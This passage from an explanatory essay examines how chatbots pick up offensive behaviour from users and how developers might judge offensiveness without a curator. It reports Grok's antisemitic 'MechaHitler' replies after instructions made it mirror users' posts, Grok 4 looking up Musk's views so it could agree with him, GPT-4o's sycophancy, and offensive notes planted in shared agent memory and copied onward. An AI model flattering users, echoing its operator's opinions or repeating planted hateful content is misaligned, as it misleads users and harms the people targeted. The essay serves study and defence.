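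OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people enjoy flattery for a day and then regret it, but not when someone is still pleased after a year that the chatbot echoes their contempt for their neighbours.

### How posts on X reached Grok

Grok can offend many people at once because, like Tay, it replies to users in public. The Intercept (2025) reported that on 8 July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate". It also repeatedly linked left-wing politics to people with names it treated as Jewish.

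xAI's explanation changed over the following days, much as Microsoft's had. On 9 July Elon Musk, the company's owner, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that users had manipulated it. In a later apology, xAI instead blamed an update to the code around the model and said the fault was independent of the language model itself. According to the company's timeline in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and restored a set of old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. These instructions made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

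The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduces the instructions that xAI held responsible. One told Grok to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response. Another told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A third described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

Users' posts supplied the tone of Grok's answers and probably some of the content. The company instructed Grok to copy that tone, and a separate instruction made offence acceptable whatever the user had written. With such instructions, someone who asks Grok a neutral question beneath an extremist post might get an extremist answer, even though neither that person nor the post's author was trying to teach Grok anything.

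The timing suggests that the company's change triggered the offensive replies. Extremist posts had been on X long before 7 July, so their presence alone can't explain why Grok changed overnight. xAI reports that it found the harmful lines through experiments that included ablations, in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see what changes. If removing a line stops the offensive replies, that line was necessary to produce them, but the posts Grok was told to imitate may have been necessary too.

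Journalists could confirm what Grok had posted, but not what the code had done. The fact-checking site PolitiFact asked xAI how it was dealing with hate speech and received no answer, though the company did publish Grok's new instructions. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok had also engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, and xAI had blamed "an unauthorized modification" to its instructions. By xAI's own account, a change on its side was at least partly the cause in both cases.

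### When a chatbot reads its own scandal

When a chatbot reads posts or web pages as it answers, the text affects its reply without changing the model. Cleaning the training data doesn't protect against this, because the text was never part of that data. An expert interviewed by Michigan Public considered chatbots with live internet access riskier for this reason. A filter on the finished reply can still help, and on the evening of 8 July Grok's account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

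A week later, Grok's web searches brought its own scandal into its replies. When people asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found the widely shared joke about "MechaHitler", as xAI admitted in a statement quoted in another post by Willison (2025). Nobody had to plant the answer, because Grok drew on the posts and articles people had written about its earlier offensive output.

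The same statement shows that an operator can also influence answers this way. When asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 sometimes looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject so that it could agree with the company. A reader who saw only the answer couldn't have known whether it reflected the public's opinions, the company's instructions or Musk's posts. xAI dealt with both problems by changing the instructions.

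Posts on X can also affect Grok later, because SpacexAI trains on them unless their authors have opted out. The company filters the posts for quality and safety, but someone who never talks to Grok can still influence it twice, first when it reads their post and again when a later version is trained on that post.

### Memory that only one person can change

OpenAI also responded to the GPT-4o affair by promising to let users personalise ChatGPT more. Much of this depends on memory. The assistant keeps notes about a user, or looks up their earlier chats, and uses them in later conversations. If each user has a separate memory, a troll can fill their own with slurs without passing them on to anyone else.

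The drawback is that one person's assistant may become more offensive in private. Suppose someone laughs at a cruel joke about immigrants. The assistant records that the user likes this kind of humour, offers another joke the next day, and receives more praise. On Safebot, another user would eventually see such a joke and might object, but here the only person who sees it is the one who enjoys it.

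OpenAI has seen a similar problem with flattery. It reports that what a chatbot remembers about its users makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. It doesn't report whether memory also makes replies more insulting or hateful. An adult who wants rude jokes may be doing no harm, but the people a chatbot demeans can still suffer if the user sends them the replies or acts on what the chatbot encouraged.

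Private habits can also end up in a shared model. When Anthropic has permission to train on a conversation, the training data can include the user's custom style and preferences. This context may help a developer see that the user had asked for a rude reply. Without it, the reply could look like an ordinary example of how to talk to people.

### Memory that several people can change

The old problem returns when users share saved data. Gemini users can build small apps with a feature called Canvas and share them through a link. Google warns that anyone with the public link can view and edit the data saved with such an app. If a teacher made a vocabulary quiz that stored its example sentences this way, a pupil could replace one with an insult about a classmate, and everyone who opened the quiz might see it. This could happen without a model learning anything, though Google doesn't describe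 any case of it.

The risk grows when agents, assistants that carry out tasks by themselves, both read a shared memory and write to it. One agent may read an offensive note and include it in a summary, which the next agent reads. If agents consult each offensive note in 40 tasks before somebody removes it, and copy it into a new note in 5% of those tasks, each note produces two new ones on average, and the number of offensive notes doubles with each round of copying. If somebody removes each note after ten tasks instead, the average falls to one half, and the copying soon stops.

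Whether the content spreads therefore depends on how quickly people notice it and how readily agents repeat it. Neither OpenAI's account of memory nor Google's notice gives a figure for either, so they don't show how common the problem is. SimSimi's database, in effect a memory that all its users can write to, is a warning, but a modern model may detect an insult in its notes and not repeat it. A developer could measure this fairly easily by planting mild insults in a test memory and counting how many reach another user.

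Recording who wrote each note, as Safebot does for its lessons, would help the developer remove a troll's additions. Removing them becomes harder once agents have rewritten the notes in their own words, unless each summary lists its sources.

### Models that keep changing after release

Most of these assistants change in steps, with a new version every few weeks or months, which leaves time for testing between versions. A model that learned continuously from its users would leave no such time and would be closer to Tay as Microsoft described it. SpacexAI comes closest to announcing such a model, saying that Grok is "continuously refined on new data" after the date of its latest listed training material. Google says more cautiously that it may periodically update its models.

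SpacexAI says it refines Grok "continuously", but doesn't explain how often, whether the new data include conversations, or what tests each change must pass. The only extra material it names for Grok 4.6 is anonymised data from Cursor, a programming tool, which is an unlikely source of insults. The summary gives no figures on whether Grok's replies become more or less offensive as the company refines it. The statement is evidence that the model changes after release, but not that users can teach it offensive behaviour during that time.

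The GPT-4o update suggests that faster learning could make a bad change harder to undo. OpenAI took about three days to see that the model was misbehaving, and about another day to fully restore the old version. It could do this because it had a recent working version. If it had been updating the model every day, it might have made two or three more changes on top of the faulty one before anyone noticed.

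Removing one person's contribution is harder still. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic won't use it for future training, but the policy includes no promise to remove its effects from models already trained on it. To find out whether continuous learning makes a chatbot more offensive, a developer could keep a frozen copy and regularly send the same hostile and ordinary messages to both versions. If only the learning version became more offensive, the cause would be something it learned after the copy was made, though the developer would still have to work out whether that came from users.

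## Who decides what is offensive when there is no curator?

Two users can disagree in good faith about whether a joke is cruel. Most methods for finding trolls assume that each message has one correct label, so they can misclassify an honest minority as trolls. A developer without a curator can follow the majority, give each group its own version of the chatbot, choose a panel to represent the users, or approve only what people on opposing sides accept. With each option, the developer still decides whose objections count. Requiring approval from opposing sides has the most evidence from real use, but that evidence comes from notes on social media posts.

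### How much honest people disagree

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". "Unsafe" covered more than offence, because raters could choose it solely for misinformation or political content.

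Company experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34%. The experts were stricter on 30% of all conversations, calling them unsafe when the crowd had called them safe, and the crowd was stricter on the other 4%. The crowd's labels weren't necessarily wrong, since the experts also wrote the company's guidelines and may have applied them more closely.

Aroyo and colleagues admit that sincere disagreement is hard to separate from careless work. Someone who marks all 350 conversations as safe behaves exactly like the "safe troll" in Ju and colleagues' benchmark, but may just be hard to offend.

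*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that neither a rater's race nor gender alone made much difference to safety ratings, though some combinations of the two did. White and South Asian women reported more problems than men of the same background, while East Asian women were much less likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, but politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on the toxicity ratings. Agreement among women was the same as among men, at 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A separate standard for each sex would therefore leave most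 of the disagreement in place.

### When a classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse

A safety classifier can learn its raters' misunderstandings and apply them systematically. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained one on about 25,000 tweets labelled by paid workers. Among tweets that the workers had judged inoffensive, it marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white Americans. A classifier trained on another dataset wrongly marked 26% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. A widely used commercial tool gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, but gave "I saw him yesterday", which means the same thing to speakers of the dialect, a score under 10%.

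Errors like these could get an honest helper banned. Suppose a chatbot removes anyone if a classifier flags at least half of their ten lessons, and all ten are harmless. At the first classifier's error rates, the rule would remove 53% of helpers who write in African American English and about 0.1% of the others. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the tweets in that dataset came from a search for terms on a hate-speech list, and ordinary lessons contain fewer such words.

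Raters are part of the problem, and giving them context helps. When Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when workers were told the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers given this context may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

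Newer systems still make such mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, which often blocked replies to hate speech, as well as slurs reclaimed by the targeted group, but missed hatred expressed in coded language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, ranging from a word list to two current moderation models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine languages but still performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

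Reward models seem to share the bias, though the evidence is weaker. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate test conversations into African American English. This made all 17 reward models they tested worse at predicting which reply people preferred, by four percentage points on average. Every model also gave higher scores to the standard English versions. But with pairs of texts written by people, only six models clearly favoured standard English, so some of the bias may have been a reaction to awkward translation.

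*Not Safe for All* (2026) found that the size and direction of the error depend on the filter and the dialect. One filter for image generators blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than the same prompts in standard English, while Indian English made almost no difference. Typing errors didn't have the same effect, so the filters weren't just reacting to unfamiliar spelling. A developer who downloads a classifier would have to test it on the dialects that the chatbot's users write.

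### One rule for everyone, set by the majority

A majority rule is easy to explain and gives no single person the power to decide. It also suits a chatbot that talks to strangers, because the chatbot must either use a reply or not. People within each group also disagree so much that there is often no united minority to overrule.

Voting works poorly when only a few users recognise an insult. Suppose ten users label each lesson, as on SimSimi, and the chatbot rejects it if at least five call it offensive. If one user in ten knows that a word is a slur, the chatbot will reject a lesson containing it about once in 600 times. Requiring only two objections raises the chance of rejection to 26%, but then any two trolls among the ten can block a harmless lesson.

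Majority voting also discards information that could help in training. Ali and colleagues trained seven models on their toxicity ratings and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority vote. Keeping every rating also left more examples to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

### A separate version for each group

Chkroun and Azaria suggest that their chatbot, Safebot, could use only what a user and that user's friends had taught it. Alternatively, users could choose an audience for each lesson they teach, such as friends, friends of friends, or everyone. The researchers haven't tested either plan.

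Separate versions of the chatbot are probably the best answer to honest differences in taste. Friends who enjoy insulting each other could keep their jokes without exposing strangers to them. A troll with a thousand fake accounts would reach only people who had accepted one as a friend. Separate versions also suit reclaimed slurs, which, as Sap and colleagues point out, remain offensive when outsiders use them, because a chatbot that learns such a word from one community and repeats it to everybody is using it as an outsider.

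Small groups would have less to teach, however. At about six lessons each, as in Safebot's experiment, ten friends would start with about 60 lessons. The chatbots that started with 564 still had no suitable reply to 26.5% of what people said. Sharing lessons more widely gives chatbots more replies, but the lessons soon stop being private. If everyone has 50 friends, and no two of a person's friends know each other or have another friend in common, a lesson shared with friends of friends can reach 2,500 people.

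The greater danger is to people whom the group likes to insult. Suppose 29 pupils in a class of 30 share a chatbot and teach it jokes about the one they left out. Pupils in Ireland received insults directly when they typed their names into SimSimi. The excluded pupil would be spared that, which is a real benefit, but couldn't object to the jokes, and the pupils who could object enjoy them. Safebot would count each joke that nobody criticised as a success. The chatbot would keep the bullying going, and a single screenshot could show the jokes to the excluded pupil.

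The same applies to hate speech. The members can agree on what they may say to each other, but they can't decide among themselves what they may do to other people.

Some rules would therefore have to apply to every version. A developer could ban threats, sexual content for children and insults about named private individuals, and keep what a group teaches the chatbot out of conversations with anyone outside that group. Outsiders would also need a way to report offensive output they had seen. These rules would leave plenty of room for differences in taste, but the system would still need a little central curation because somebody must write the rules and judge the reports.

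Chkroun and Azaria also suggest that children could use a slightly older version of Safebot, because replies that have remained in use longer are more likely to be safe. This divides users by how much protection they need rather than by taste. The approach would work only if enough people had used the replies and objected to the bad ones.

### A chosen jury

Some people are better placed than others to recognise an insult. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer decide who should judge, for instance by giving women half the seats on a jury of twelve. The jurors come from people who have already labelled other messages, and they don't see the new one. A model predicts how each juror would rate it from the message's text and the juror's past ratings and background.

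The program draws 100 juries that fit the developer's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of these averages. If a rating of 1 means "slightly toxic" and the median is 1.1, the program marks the message as toxic. It predicts ratings for individuals rather than groups, so two Black women on the jury can disagree.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries for judging comments. Among the 16 moderators whose juries could be analysed, the juries' share of non-White people was 2.9 times that of the original raters. These juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagreed about more than usual. The researchers' model predicted the chosen jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary classifier.

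The best reason to use a jury is that it shows users whose judgement the classifier follows. Of the raters whose labels trained the ordinary classifier, 74% were White. A chatbot could publish the make-up of its jury, let users challenge it, and give more seats to Muslims when a lesson is about Islam.

Whoever picks the jury has much of a curator's power. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. Users could elect the jury instead, though trolls with many accounts could then cast many votes.

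A model may also be poor at representing the views of people it wasn't trained on. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings of offensiveness, chatbot safety and three other qualities. Its predictions improved a lot when it was given the rater's identity, and somewhat when it was given their age, gender, race and education. Neither helped with people whose ratings weren't in the training data. The demographic details had helped mainly with raters who had an unusual combination of traits, so the model was probably recognising individuals rather than learning what their groups think.

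*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that its model predicts chatbot safety ratings more accurately than jury learning and trains about twice as fast. A chatbot would still need a fair number of labels from each juror before it could predict that juror's views.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the scheme on X that began as Birdwatch, doesn't ask anybody to choose a jury. Its program publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This approach is often called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how it predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*:

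predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *i*ₙ is the note's general quality. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

The program infers viewpoints by choosing all the numbers to fit the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty on general quality was five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, so the program attributed a note's popularity to shared views where possible. Publication depends only on *i*ₙ, which must reach 0.40.

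Suppose a town's chatbot used the same rule for lessons. Eighty of its raters live on the east bank of a river and twenty on the west. Someone asks what people on the west bank are like. Reply A is "A bit slow", and reply B is "I hear their bakery is good."

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the east bank (80 raters) | 95% | 72% |
| Approval on the west bank (20 raters) | 5% | 72% |
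| Approval overall | 77% | 72% |
| Viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0.45 | 0 |
| General quality, *i*ₙ | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of zero, and the east bank is at +1 and the west bank at −1. For reply A, the model must predict 0.95 on one side and 0.05 on the other. The midpoint is 0.50, so general quality is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and viewpoint adds or subtracts 0.45. Reply A fails although more people like it. Reply B passes because both sides like it equally, and it would still pass if the east bank had 8,000 raters.

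This calculation leaves out the penalties, which make even a good reply need enough ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the current penalty on general quality works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that pull a note's score towards zero. With equal numbers of ratings from each bank, reply B would need roughly 30 real ratings to reach 0.40, three times as many labels as SimSimi collects for each lesson.

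### How well bridging works, and whether it suits a chatbot

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, compared bridging with a rule that required 84% of raters to approve a note. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In a later survey, the figure for bridging was 26%, so the first result may have been unusually good. Democrats and Republicans both found the bridging notes more helpful, by about three and ten percentage points respectively.

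The main drawback is that many good notes never appear. *Needs More Ratings* examined 529,847 notes that had met every other main condition but fell short of the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them, 178,783, would have passed with more ratings of the same quality. Even a site with about 1.5 million raters didn't collect enough ratings for these notes, so a chatbot with few users could take a very long time to approve a lesson.

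Placing viewpoints on a single line may also be too simple, because a chatbot's users may divide one way over religion and another way over football. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses a single line to avoid reading too much into its data, and that it publishes a note only if the predicted ratings are high from the camps on both sides. Bridging protects people from insults that divide the main factions, but not from prejudices those factions share. If the line mainly reflects politics, and both political camps enjoy jokes about deaf people, those jokes will earn a high score for general quality.

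Trolls can also exploit the need for agreement. If the 20 raters on the west bank were trolls who rejected a kind reply, that reply would get the same ratings as reply A and fail too. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, notes that X has added defences such as detecting groups of accounts that rate the same notes. A large group of trolls might still be able to block harmless lessons, though it would find it harder to get an insult approved.

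The chatbot should ask raters whether a reply is acceptable, not whether they like it. If it asks whether they like it, "I love going to church" may be rejected because it divides people, even though it insults nobody. The chatbot should also require raters to agree before it accepts a lesson, not before it removes one. Otherwise, a reply that offends one group would stay in use for as long as another group defended it.

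X's ratings could also train a language model. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model that predicts how different kinds of users would rate a draft note and uses those predictions to estimate its general quality. The language model would then learn to write notes that score well, while people continued to rate them. The researchers, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, report no trial. They warn that the model might learn to be persuasive rather than accurate, or settle on a bland, inoffensive style. Blandness would be tolerable in a chatbot that had been insulting people, but it would remove much of the reason to let the public teach it.

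Bridging was designed for notes on posts, and none of these studies tested it on a chatbot taught by its users. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used the same formula to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both support, so the method isn't limited to notes. But those participants had come together to look for agreement, while many people who teach a chatbot only want to amuse themselves.

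Even Community Notes doesn't fully separate bad faith from dissent. In the 2022 version, a rater's votes counted only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the program's provisional verdicts. This rule, along with similar ones for people who wrote notes, excluded about half of the raters, probably including many trolls. On a chatbot, the same rule would exclude the ratings of a deaf user who objected to jokes that everyone else approved, if such jokes made up more than about a third of the lessons that counted towards that user's score.
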